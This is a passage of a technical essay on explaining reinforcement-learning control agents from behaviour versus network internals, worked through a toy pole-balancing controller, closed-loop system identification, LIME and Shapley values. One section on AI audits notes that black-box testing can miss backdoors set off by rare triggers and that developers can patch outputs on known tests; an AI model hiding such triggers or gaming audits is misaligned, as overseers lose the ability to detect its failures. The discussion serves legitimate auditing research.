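# Explaining control agents from their behaviour, and what this leaves out compared with examining the network inside

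## What a model-agnostic explanation of a control agent is

A control agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and acts to influence it. Examples include a car's cruise control and a neural network that plays a video game or makes a simulated robot walk. Engineers design some control agents by hand and train others with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. When such an agent does something surprising, or is about to be used where unexpected behaviour could do damage, people want to know why it acts as it does.

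A model-agnostic explanation uses only the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs, its outputs and what happened next. An internals-based explanation uses the weights, gradients or activations of the network that computes the actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and makes a similar distinction between methods tied to one type of agent and methods that treat the agent as a black box.

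### A small closed loop

Take a pole that a controller has to keep upright. Let x(t) be its lean at time step t, in degrees, and u(t) the push that the controller applies. A crude description of the pole is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

and a simple controller for it is u(t) = −k·x(t).

The lean x is the *state*, meaning everything about the environment that affects what happens next. A real pole's state would also include its speed, which this toy example leaves out. The step from x(t) to x(t+1) is a *transition*. The controller's formula is its *policy*, the rule that maps an agent's observations, and its memory if it has one, to an action or a distribution over actions.

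With a = 1.2, b = 1 and k = 0.7, the pole leans 20 per cent further at every step if left alone. With the controller running, substitution gives x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) = 0.5·x(t), so a lean of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. This halving is a property of the system as a whole, which is called a *closed loop* because the agent and environment run together and each action affects later observations.

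Most environments are noisier than this. A *Markov chain* is a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A *Markov decision process* adds actions and rewards. Saulières defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and a reward function that scores each action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the cumulative reward. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s,u) is the expected return if the agent first takes action u in s and then follows the policy. If the policy is fixed and uses only the current state, the decision process becomes a Markov chain. Often the agent sees only part of the state, and then a good policy may need memory.

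### Three things called a model

The word "model" has three meanings in this literature. In "model-agnostic" it means the system being explained, a usage that comes from work on classifiers. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argued for treating any trained predictor as a black-box function and keeping the explanation separate from it.

In "model-based" and "model-free" reinforcement learning, the model is the agent's model of its environment. A model-based method works out a policy using the transition and reward functions, known or learned, while a model-free method doesn't use these functions. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, moves its estimate of Q(s,u) a little towards r + γ·max Q(s′,u′) after each transition. This target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The update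 uses the observed s′, so the method never has to predict it.

A *surrogate* is a simpler, readable model, such as a small decision tree, that the explainer fits to imitate the agent's outputs. A model-agnostic explanation of a model-based agent can use a surrogate model without contradiction, because "model" means something different in each term.

### The definition

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They then ask that an attribution method, one that divides the credit for an output among the input features, give identical results for any two such networks. Their name for this requirement is implementation invariance. Control agents need one adjustment, because an agent with memory can respond differently to the same input at different times. What has to match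 is the *input-output law*: the full relation between every possible input history and the agent's outputs. An explaining procedure E is then model-agnostic if

E(f) = E(g) whenever f and g have the same input-output law.

One controller for the pole might multiply the lean, x, by −0.7. Another might first compute 1.2x, the lean that the pole would reach if left alone, and then pick the push that brings it to 0.5x instead. The two push identically at every lean, since 0.5x − 1.2x = −0.7x. Only the second makes a small prediction about the environment, and no model-agnostic explanation can show which of them is running.

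Sundararajan and colleagues consider this blindness a virtue. A network with more parameters than it needs can settle into different parameter values that compute the same function, depending on how training started, and they see no reason for attributions to differ when the function is the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the same rule on the grounds that attributions that break it may carry information about the architecture, but someone studying the architecture would want that information.

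The equation constrains what an explanation depends on, not how it is computed. The gradient of an output with respect to an input depends only on the function, so it satisfies the equation, even though software usually computes it by working backwards through the network's layers. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, satisfies it for the same reason, since it adds up such gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual one. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation do not satisfy it, because they replace gradients with finite differences and combine these layer by layer. The chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general, so the result can depend on how the network splits up the calculation. A strictly model-agnostic explanation must therefore satisfy the equation and also be computed only from recorded or queried behaviour.

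### What the explainer still has to choose

The equality holds only while E stays the same. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts integrated gradients to inputs that influence one another, states that invariance compares two models under the same explanation set-up, and that changing the set-up should change the attributions.

One choice the explainer makes is the form of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by querying the black box on altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model to the outputs, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The explainer picks the family of simple models and the penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues rightly present this freedom as an advantage, but their own example also shows a limitation. They apply a linear explanation to a neural network that rates "This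 is not bad." as positive, and both "not" and "bad" get positive weights. Only the two words together carry the positive meaning, and a sum of separate word weights cannot represent that interaction.

The explanation also depends on which inputs are tested. Suppose the pole controller never pushes harder than 5. Tests at leans up to 7 degrees call for pushes of at most 4.9, so they yield the same data, and the same explanation, as the same controller without the limit. (The definition guarantees that controllers with equal laws get equal explanations, but not the converse.) *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists this dependence on the chosen sample among the disadvantages of model-agnostic methods.

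Someone also has to decide which variables make up the state and how finely to divide them. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, divide an agent's state space into box-shaped regions and describe how the agent moves among them. For an agent learning a maze over 750 episodes, this gives 12 regions. The number depends on a penalty they set, and a heavier penalty would give a coarser map of the same behaviour.

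### How much an explainer can reach

With *logs only*, the explainer has a record that somebody else collected. In the pole's log, every push is −0.7 times the lean, so the explainer can work out k for the leans that occurred. The log doesn't determine a and b, because push and lean always changed in proportion. It fits a = 1.2 and b = 1 just as well as a = 0.5 and b = 0. The second pair describes a pole that rights itself and is unaffected by the pushes.

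*Queries with chosen inputs* let the explainer give the agent a lean that isn't in the log, such as 40 degrees, and record its push. If the agent has memory, each query has to be a whole input history, and the explainer must be able to reset the agent between queries. *Control of the environment* also lets the explainer set the starting lean, substitute a push of their own (which separates a from b at once), or weaken the motor and observe how the loop responds. Access to *weights and activations* lets the explainer examine the computation itself.

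Writers on AI auditing instead classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to query a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or output probabilities, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the system further. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation and training data. These terms are not standard. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use "grey-box" for access to deployment logs, prompts and traces of an agent's actions, but not the model's weights. They also point out that real access is often fragmentary, with weights but no training data, or logs but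 no system prompt. It is therefore safer to ask exactly what an explainer was able to do than to rely on these labels.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their most basic argument is that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions. Queries can reveal a failure but cannot show that there is none. If the explainer knows that the pole controller is linear, one query at any nonzero lean is enough to determine k and therefore the whole law. Nobody knows anything comparable about a large network. It has too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators guess which ones are relevant and can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off.

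Casper and colleagues also raise practical objections. An auditor working from outside cannot separate a model from a filter on its inputs or outputs. A developer who knows the tests can patch the outputs on those tests without fixing the flaw. Explanations produced by altering the input and observing the output often fail to identify which features cause the decision. White-box access also makes the search for failures more efficient, since gradients indicate which changes to an input will do damage. They cite work in which such access produced stronger attacks on reinforcement learning agents. They grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that the tools for reading internal representations remain imperfect.

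In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an audit cannot do without query access to the trained system. None of the training data, the training procedure or the architecture alone determines the system's behaviour, because the same data or procedure can produce many different models. Queries give evidence about the system itself. An auditor can use them to test situations that have not arisen yet, and can reuse them when the developer changes the architecture. They also expose few trade secrets. Cen and Alur note that queries do not reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and often do not show how to address a fault. Their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice seems too strong, since they later list making audit evidence reflect the deployed system as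 a concern for future work.

Black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, and Cen and Alur say themselves that it does not suffice in every context. Whether it does depends largely on the property being tested. They treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, where the hypothesis c(f) ≤ 0 means that system f complies, and ask what evidence would justify rejecting it. If c concerns an average, such as the gap in selection rates between two groups of job applicants, sampling can estimate it. For a New York City law on hiring tools, they doubt that an auditor with the right test distribution needs more than black-box access. If c concerns a maximum, such as the worst loss over a huge set of inputs, sampling may find a bad case, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Sampling can therefore easily estimate how hard the pole controller pushes on average,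 but it is hard to determine this way whether the controller ever pushes in the wrong direction.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that even access to output probabilities can let an evaluator work out details of a model's architecture. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for step-changes in capability. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access to leading systems, and they get it at the developer's discretion. An outsider may therefore have only a system's behaviour to work with.

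### What the inside offers

Several methods examine the network's internals. Gradient methods measure how strongly an output responds to changes in each input or internal unit. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as the position of an obstacle, from the activations. Sparse autoencoders represent the activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Internal interventions change activations or weights to test the effect on behaviour. Circuit analysis tries to trace a behaviour to particular units and connections.

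Many of these methods aim at *mechanistic understanding*, which means knowing which internal parts and operations produce a behaviour well enough to predict what changing them will do. Having the weights does not by itself provide this understanding. For the earlier controller that computes 0.5x − 1.2x, someone with mechanistic understanding can predict that halving its internal 1.2 will change the push to −0.1x. The loop will then run as 1.2x − 0.1x = 1.1x, and the pole will fall. The controller that multiplies by −0.7 has no such part to halve. Casper and colleagues value mechanistic understanding because it can provide evidence that a failure is absent across broad classes of inputs. However, the thorough analyses they cite concern networks doing simple tasks, and in 2024 they called scaling up such work an open challenge.

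### Why control is not classification

Most of these ideas were developed for systems that take one input and return one answer. Bewley and colleagues give several reasons why control is harder to explain: the data are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, past experience and present policy influence each other, learning agents explore at random, and there is no clear notion of predictive accuracy.

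In the pole example, each step depends on the one before, since every lean is half the previous one. Because the agent balances the pole well, the pole is nearly upright after the first few steps and stays there, so a thousand steps from a single run provide very little information about large leans.

An agent's actions also affect its later inputs, so small errors can grow. A classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph. If the true controller has k = 0.25 and a surrogate has k = 0.15, their pushes at a lean of one degree differ by a tenth of a unit, which might count as a close match in a step-by-step comparison near upright. But when each runs in the loop, the true controller gives x(t+1) = 0.95·x(t), so the pole slowly recovers, while the surrogate gives x(t+1) = 1.05·x(t), so the lean grows until the pole falls.

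There is also no correct label for each step. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, any k between 0.2 and 2.2 eventually brings the pole upright, so at a lean of 8 degrees every push between −1.6 and −17.6 belongs to some policy that works. Which push is best depends on how heavily effort and delay are penalised, and on the pushes that will follow. Bewley and colleagues observe that many existing methods avoid these difficulties by using classification tools to explain the action at a single moment. They think such explanations are valuable, but the explanations leave out the dynamics.

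## Choosing the question and collecting the data

Someone who asks why a walking robot fell may want to know which sensor reading led to the last step, whether the robot would have fallen on a drier floor, or whether its policy aims to keep it upright at all. These questions need different data, and a recording of the fall may not be enough to answer any of them, so it is better to choose the question before collecting data.

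| Question | Least access that could answer it | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do here? | Logs, if they contain this situation and the history before it; otherwise queries | The action, several times over if the policy is random |
| Which inputs matter? | Queries with chosen inputs | Actions before and after changing an input, alone and with others |
| Where does it end up? | Logs of whole runs, for the usual starting states; control of the environment for other starting states | Sequences of states, including how each run ends |
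| When does it fail? | Logs, for failures that have already happened; control of the environment to look for new ones | Runs from difficult starting states and under disturbances |
| What is it trying to do? | Control of the environment | Responses to disturbances of the variables that it may be keeping steady |
| What does it know? | Queries, for knowledge that affects its actions; activations for the rest | Actions in situations that differ only in the fact concerned |
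| How does it compute this? | Weights and activations | Internal measurements and interventions |

The middle column lists the minimum access each question needs, which doesn't guarantee an answer. Finding out which inputs matter requires querying the agent, because inputs in a log tend to change together. For example, rain makes the robot's camera image darker and the floor more slippery, so a log from rainy days can't show which of the two makes the robot slow down.

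### One log, two environments

Most explainers start with a log because somebody already has one. Control engineers often do the same in system identification, which fits models to measured inputs and outputs. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) lists the usual reasons for collecting data with the controller running: some systems are unstable without it, some have feedback that nobody can switch off without damage, and most often the data come from normal operation, where switching the controller off would cost too much. System identification methods have difficulty with such data because the controller's action depends on the state, which is also why the pole's log left a and b undetermined.

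Suppose the controller now has gain k = 0.8, and consider two environments it might be working in. The *falling pole* has a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, and the *self-righting pole* has a = 0.9 and b = 0.25. With the controller running, the loops are

falling pole: x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.5·0.8)·x(t) = 0.7·x(t)

self-righting pole: x(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.25·0.8)·x(t) = 0.7·x(t)

From a lean of 10 degrees, the two logs are identical, with leans of 10, 7, 4.9 and 3.43 and pushes of −8, −5.6, −3.92 and −2.744. But the explanation "the controller keeps the pole from falling" is correct only for the falling pole. Without the controller, that pole leans 10 per cent further at every step, while the self-righting pole still comes upright, only more slowly.

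Every pair with a = 0.7 + 0.8b fits. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, analyse the same case and find that adding any number to b, and that number times the gain to a, doesn't make the fit worse. They point out that knowing the gain doesn't help. The gain determines the slope of the line that a and b lie on, but not where they are on it. Random gusts of wind don't help either. A gust changes the lean, and the push changes in proportion, so both poles still obey x(t+1) = 0.7·x(t) + gust.

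Data collected under feedback can still answer some questions. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) works through a simple example in which both the process and its controller are unknown. The data cannot separate the gain of the process from the gain of the controller, but they do determine the process's time constant, which measures how quickly it responds. A log that cannot separate the agent's contribution from the environment's may therefore still be useful to someone who only wants to know how fast the loop recovers.

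### Adding a test signal

To separate a from b, the push has to vary for some reason other than the lean. Let the explainer add a signal e, chosen independently of the lean, so that u(t) = −0.8·x(t) + e(t). The loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.7·x(t) + b·e(t)

At a lean of 10 degrees with the signal e = 1, the push is −7 instead of −8. The falling pole then moves to 7.5 degrees and the self-righting pole to 7.25. Without the signal, both would have moved to 7. The difference is b, which is 0.5 for the falling pole and 0.25 for the self-righting pole, and a follows from a = 0.7 + 0.8b.

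Changing the controller also works. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) shows that runs with two gains give two equations for a and b, which have a unique solution exactly when the gains differ. If the lean shrinks to 0.7 of its value at each step with k = 0.8, and to 0.9 of its value with k = 0.4, then a − 0.8b = 0.7 and a − 0.4b = 0.9, so b = 0.5 and a = 1.1. Someone studying a trained agent could try this with versions saved at different points in its training, if their policies differ enough.

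Sometimes the policy itself supplies the variation. If the controller reacts one step late, with u(t) = −0.8·x(t−1), the loop becomes x(t+1) = a·x(t) − 0.8b·x(t−1), and an ordinary log determines a and b separately. Gustavsson and colleagues give an exact condition for when this works with fixed linear controllers, which is roughly that the controller must be complex enough relative to the environment. To check this, the explainer must already know how complex the environment is. The log can't show this, because many environments of greater complexity would produce the same closed-loop data. So even if a model fits a log very well, many other models may fit it just as well.

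### Persistent excitation

Engineers call a signal *persistently exciting* when it varies in enough independent ways to determine the unknowns. *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) defines a single input as persistently exciting of order L if no fixed linear relation, other than the one with all coefficients zero, holds for every run of L successive values. In the pole's log, every push is 0.7 times the push before it, so u(t+1) − 0.7·u(t) = 0 throughout. The pushes are therefore persistently exciting of order 1 but not of order 2.

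Order 2 is what the pole needs. Willems and colleagues prove a result for any controllable linear system, meaning one whose inputs can steer it from any state to any other. If the system has n state variables and its input is persistently exciting of order n + 1, then the recorded inputs and states, stacked as the rows of a matrix, have no linear dependence among them. Two columns are enough to check this for the pole, with pushes in the upper row and leans in the lower:

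ordinary log: pushes −8 and −5.6, leans 10 and 7, determinant (−8)(7) − (−5.6)(10) = 0

falling pole with a test signal of 1 at the first step only: pushes −7 and −6, leans 10 and 7.5, determinant (−7)(7.5) − (−6)(10) = 7.5

A zero determinant means one of the two equations for a and b is a multiple of the other. With the test signal, the equations are 10a − 7b = 7.5 and 7.5a − 6b = 5.25, and the only solution is a = 1.1, b = 0.5.

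Larger systems need richer input signals. A pure sine wave is persistently exciting only of order 2, because each of its values is a fixed combination of the previous two. That is enough for a pole described by its lean alone, but a pole described by lean and speed needs order 3. For a linear robot with 20 fully measured state variables and 6 motors, the bound that Willems and colleagues give for a random input is 153 time steps of exact measurements. Real measurements are noisy, and real robots and learned policies are not linear, so the bound is useful for seeing how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the system, but it shouldn't be used to decide exactly how much to collect.

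Test signals also disturb the system, and safety or production limits usually cap how far its output may vary. Gustavsson and colleagues compared experiments that cause the same output variance and found that removing the controller has no inherent advantage. For a noisy first-order system, such as the pole in a gusty room, the best experiment under such a cap uses feedback together with either a random test signal or a switch between two controllers. They think it plausible that this holds more generally, but do not prove it. Their rule of thumb is to let a controller reduce the variation as far as it can, then add a test signal until the variation reaches the permitted limit. An explainer can therefore leave the agent running, which is the only practical choice with the falling pole. *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026) also keeps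 the controller on for systems that are unstable on their own, because only the loop has to be stable during data collection.

Analysing good data as if there were no feedback can give misleading results. An exercise from Linköping University supplies 10,000 measurements from a simulated loop whose true equations the student can look up. Spectral analysis, a standard way to estimate how a system responds at each frequency, produces a peak that the true system doesn't have, with a narrow confidence band around it. The peak comes from noise that the controller feeds back into the input. A parametric model of the right size but without a description of the noise is also far off, while one that includes a suitable noise model comes very close to the true system. The successful fit uses the prediction-error method, which picks the parameters that best predict each output from the data before it.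 Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) brings the common versions of this method for closed-loop data into a single framework.

Gustavsson and colleagues describe a more drastic error. Without a test signal, methods that don't require a cause to come before its effect can return the inverse of the controller instead of the environment. For the pole, such a method would give the lean as −1.25 times the push, which is just the controller's own rule, u = −0.8x, solved for x.

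### Coverage

The test signal shows how the pole behaves at every lean only because the pole is linear. A neural network may follow one rule near upright and another at 10 degrees, so the explainer also needs *coverage*, meaning data from all the parts of the state space that the question concerns. Logs contain only the states that the agent visits. In the data that Bewley and colleagues use, for example, each record is a pair of successive states, drawn from the distribution that the agent's own behaviour produces, with a label for the version of the agent that was running. The records leave out the action, so they can't be used to separate the agent's policy from its environment, but they are sufficient for describing where the agent goes, which is what Bewley and colleagues want.

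Even in gusty weather, a well-controlled pole doesn't reach the large leans that were missing from the earlier run. If gusts with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees hit the pole at every step, the controller with k = 0.8 holds the standard deviation of the lean to about 0.7 degrees. If the gusts are normally distributed, a lean of 7 degrees is ten standard deviations from the mean and will not occur in any log of practical length. In the falling pole, raising the gain to 2 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.5 degrees. Pelckmans notes that control and identification conflict, because a controller should keep deviations small with limited effort, while identification needs inputs with substantial energy.

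The earlier limit of 5 on the push would not show up in such a log, because with k = 0.8 it applies only beyond 6.25 degrees. Yet the limit determines whether the falling pole can recover, since above 25 degrees the pole gains more than 2.5 degrees per step by itself and a push of 5 removes only 2.5. A small test signal near upright would separate a from b very precisely but still miss the limit. Starting one run at 10 degrees would reveal it, because the push would be −5 instead of −8. That run would also distinguish the two environments, because push and lean would no longer be proportional. The falling pole would move to 8.5 degrees and the self-righting pole to 7.75.

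### What each kind of data costs

Logs take little effort to collect and add no risk. They record conditions that a tester might not think of, such as a worn motor or an odd floor, and they show how often each situation comes up. Like the pole's log, they have poor coverage and inputs that vary together.

The explainer can run the policy on chosen inputs without carrying out its actions, so there is no risk of a physical accident. These queries show how the action depends on one input while the others stay fixed, but not what the action leads to. The explainer can also easily construct inputs that could never occur, such as a camera image with a grey square in the middle, and an agent's response to these may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

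A *disturbed rollout* is a run in the environment during which the explainer interferes, for example by pushing the pole or adding noise to the motor command. It shows whether the agent recovers and how errors build up. This kind of data is the hardest to collect, because every observation takes a run and a reset, and on real hardware the run may cause damage. A simulator removes that danger but may differ from the real environment in the very respect being tested. It therefore makes sense to use logs to find which states are common and queries to find where the policy changes sharply, and then to run the disturbed rollouts in those states.

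Whether a disturbance can separate a from b also depends on where it enters. A gust acts on the lean and, as shown earlier, can't separate them, but noise in the motor command or a false sensor reading can. If the sensor reads one degree too high, the controller pushes 0.8 harder than it would for the true lean, which has the same effect as a test signal of −0.8.

### Does the agent have a memory?

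An agent's current and past observations also tend to vary together, so an explainer can confuse their effects just as a log confuses a with b. Consider a controller that pushes harder when the lean is growing:

u(t) = −0.8·x(t) − 0.5·[x(t) − x(t−1)]

When the controller acts on the falling pole, the pole's lean soon shrinks by about 23 per cent at each step. The previous lean is then about 1.29 times the current one, so the controller's formula reduces to u(t) ≈ −0.65·x(t). A memoryless controller with k = 0.65 fits the later part of the log equally well and makes the pole recover at the same rate.

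We can test for memory by presenting the same current observation after different histories and comparing the actions. When the lean is now 4 degrees, this controller pushes −3.2 − 1 = −4.2 if the lean was 2 degrees a step ago, and −3.2 + 1 = −2.2 if it was 6. A memoryless controller would push equally hard both times.

A fair comparison needs trials that start from the same reset state and differ only in their histories. If the policy is random, each history must be tried many times so that the distributions of actions can be compared. A difference shows that the agent has memory, but an agent with memory may show no difference for the histories tried. For example, tests with two-step histories would miss an agent's response to a signal from 200 steps earlier. Someone who has only a log can look for moments with the same observation and check whether earlier observations help to predict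 the action, but an unrecorded input could produce the same pattern.

Many agents use *recurrent* networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Treating such an agent as memoryless causes several errors. If growing and shrinking leans are equally common, averaging the two pushes at 4 degrees gives −3.2, a push the controller made in neither case, and the spread around it looks like randomness. A memoryless surrogate can also match the log but fail when something unexpected happens. If a gust throws the pole from 0 to 4 degrees, the real controller pushes −5.2, while the surrogate with k = 0.65 pushes only −2.6. Querying the agent with single observations can also mislead, because a freshly reset network responds as it would at the start of an episode, and it may behave very differently in the middle of one.

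The same problem affects summaries that treat the closed loop as a Markov chain, unless the state includes whatever the agent remembers. Adding the previous lean to the state is enough for the controller above, but behaviour alone may not show how much history to add for a large recurrent network.

### The test for the controlled variable

Disturbances can also help reveal what an agent is trying to do. Perceptual control theory, which the American engineer and psychologist William Powers founded, holds that living things act to keep certain perceived quantities near reference values. Powers proposed a test for finding these quantities, and the psychologist Richard Marken has applied it in experiments where people control objects on a screen. The experimenter guesses which variable the agent controls, applies a disturbance that ought to change it, and checks whether the agent's actions cancel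 the effect.

The experimenter needs to know what the disturbance would do if the agent did nothing. A brief nudge to the self-righting pole fades whether or not a controller is running, so the fading isn't evidence of control. A steady wind that adds one degree per step is a better test. The pole would settle at a lean of 10 degrees without a controller, and it settles at about 3.3 with a controller at k = 0.8, so the controller opposes the wind but doesn't cancel it. The experimenter can also block the agent's view of the variable. If the agent controls the variable by sensing it, the agent should then stop opposing the disturbance.

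A disturbance also has to distinguish between the candidate variables. A car with adaptive cruise control, following another car at a constant speed, keeps both its own speed and the gap constant, so either could be the controlled variable. If the car in front slows down by 10 km/h and the follower slows down too, restoring the gap, it is controlling the gap. If the follower keeps its speed while the gap shrinks, it is controlling speed. Real systems typically hold speed on an empty road and the gap in traffic, so a result from one situation may not carry over to another. The test works well for agents that hold something steady, but an agent that tries to travel as far as possible may not hold anything steady. Even a clear result doesn't recover the agent's reward function.

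Powers also warned that when an agent controls well, the relation between the wind and the agent's pushes mostly describes the environment, not the agent's policy. If the lean stays at zero under a steady wind d, the push u must cancel the wind exactly, so b·u + d = 0, where b scales the push's effect. This gives u = −d/b, which does not depend on the controller's gain. An observer who varies the wind and records the pushes will find this regular relation and may take it for the agent's policy, a mistake Powers called the behavioural illusion.

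For the simple controller u = −kx, the pole settles at a lean of d/(1 − a + bk), and the push is −k times that lean. The table gives the results for a wind of one degree per step. The last row adds a controller that also responds to the running total of past leans. Responding to the total removes the remaining lean completely.

| Controller | Falling pole: final lean | Falling pole: final push | Self-righting pole: final lean | Self-righting pole: final push |
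|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 1.11 | −2.22 | 1.67 | −3.33 |
| k = 4 | 0.53 | −2.11 | 0.91 | −3.64 |
| k = 0.8 plus a small multiple of the running total | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

Doubling the gain from k = 2 to k = 4 changes the push by less than 10 per cent in either environment. Moving the controller with k = 4 from the falling pole to the self-righting pole changes the push by more than 70 per cent. Someone who knew only the pushes and the wind could easily conclude that the two poles have different controllers, or that the controllers with k = 2 and k = 4 are nearly the same.

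This is the reverse of the error Gustavsson and colleagues describe, in which a method returns the controller's inverse as a model of the environment. Recording the observed lean in place of the wind may not help, because good control keeps the lean so small that sensor noise can swamp it. The explainer can avoid this problem by breaking the loop. To do this, they give the controller a false lean reading of 5 degrees, keep its push from reaching the pole, and record the push. With k = 2 the push is −10 and with k = 4 it is −20, whichever pole is attached.

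## Explaining what the agent does in a given state

Feeding a controller a false reading and recording its action shows how it responds to one input. To explain a single action, an explainer usually collects many such input-action pairs near the state in question and condenses them into a readable summary. The simplest methods score how much each input influenced the action. Counterfactual methods look for changes to the state that would have produced a different action, and surrogate models approximate the whole policy.

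In the next few examples, the pole's controller also senses v, the speed of the lean in degrees per step, and follows the rule u = −1.5x − 2v. When the lean is 2 degrees and the speed is −1, the pole is already moving back toward upright, and the controller applies a push of −3 + 2 = −1.

### A straight line near one state

LIME, the local fit that Ribeiro and colleagues developed for classifiers, works the same way on a controller. Each altered copy z of the state s gets the weight

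w(z) = exp(−D(s,z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between s and z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With f(z) as the agent's action at z, the explainer looks for the simple function g that minimises

Σ w(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) penalises the complexity of g, such as the number of inputs it uses. If g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation. The controller above follows a linear rule, so an unpenalised fit gives coefficients of −1.5 for the lean and −2 for the speed, whatever the width.

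Where a policy bends, the LIME coefficient depends on the width of the neighbourhood sampled. The earlier controller, with k = 0.8 and a maximum push of 5, reaches its limit at a lean of 6.25 degrees. We can explain its action at 6 degrees by querying it there and at one lean on either side. Copies at 5.8 and 6.2 degrees give a slope of −0.8, which is the controller's gain. Copies at 5 and 7 degrees give −0.5, and copies at 2 and 10 degrees give −0.425, because the upper copy in each pair is past the limit. Each slope describes its own neighbourhood fairly, so a LIME coefficient is of little use to a reader who doesn't know the width.

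### Dividing the push among the inputs

LIME's coefficients show how the push would change if an input changed. They don't show how much of the present push each input accounts for, which is what Shapley values are for. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the action is the proceeds. Let f(C) be the action when only the inputs in the set C are known, and let n be the number of inputs. The contribution of input i is

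φ(i) = Σ [|C|!·(n − |C| − 1)!/n!]·[f(C with i added) − f(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. An equivalent recipe is to reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the action changes when input i appears, and average over all possible orders.

For the pole at x = 2 and v = −1, we count an unknown reading as zero. Revealing the lean first takes the push from 0 to −3, and revealing the speed then takes it to −1, a change of +2. Revealing the speed first takes the push from 0 to +2, and revealing the lean then takes it to −1, a change of −3. Both orders give the same contributions, −3 from the lean and +2 from the speed, which add up to the push of −1.

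*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) restates for agents the four conditions that together uniquely determine this formula. The contributions must add up to the difference between the action with all inputs known and the action with none known. If two policies are mixed in some proportion, their contributions must mix in the same proportion. Inputs that make the same difference in every combination must have equal contributions, and an input that never makes a difference must have a contribution of zero.

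These conditions don't specify what the agent would do when a reading is missing, and the answer can greatly change the explanation. Replacing a missing lean or speed with zero treats the pole as upright or still. Another option is to average the agent's actions over the states it visits that match the known readings. Suppose that whenever this pole recovers, its speed is −0.5 times its lean, and that it leans left as often as right. With nothing known, the average push is 0. A lean of 2 implies a speed of −1, and vice versa, so either reading alone gives the full push of −1. The lean and the speed therefore contribute −0.5 each. The speed's contribution has changed from +2 to −0.5, although the controller and the state are the same.

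Beechey and colleagues prefer this *conditional* average because drawing the missing values independently of the known ones can produce states that never occur, and they think an agent's response to such a state can't be interpreted. However, the conditional average can give credit to an input that the policy doesn't use. In their main example, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right with 10 miles to go, and at the second it points left with 2 miles to go. Either item identifies the junction, so each gets half the credit for the turn, even if the car uses only the arrow. In that case, independent draws would give the arrow all the credit. Independent draws are therefore better for finding out which inputs the policy uses, and the conditional average is better for finding out which information predicts the action. Beechey,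 Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier studies of agents mostly used SHAP, a popular software package that assumes independent inputs, without discussing how this affected the results.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input. A Minesweeper board of 16 squares has 65,536 sets, and each requires averaging over the board's roughly 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains one network to predict the agent's action probabilities when some inputs are masked, and a second to output the contributions for any state. It proves that the second network, if perfectly trained, would return exact values in every state that the agent visits. In practice, the explanation relies on two more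 networks, and both have little data on states that the agent seldom reaches.

### The action, the value estimate and the outcome

The same formula can divide up things other than the action. Beechey and colleagues explain behaviour by attributing the probability of the chosen action, and predictions by attributing an estimate of the expected return, made by the agent or by an observer. They explain outcomes by attributing the return the agent actually achieves. To do this, they calculate how much return the agent would lose if it acted on partial information whenever it was in state s and normally everywhere else.

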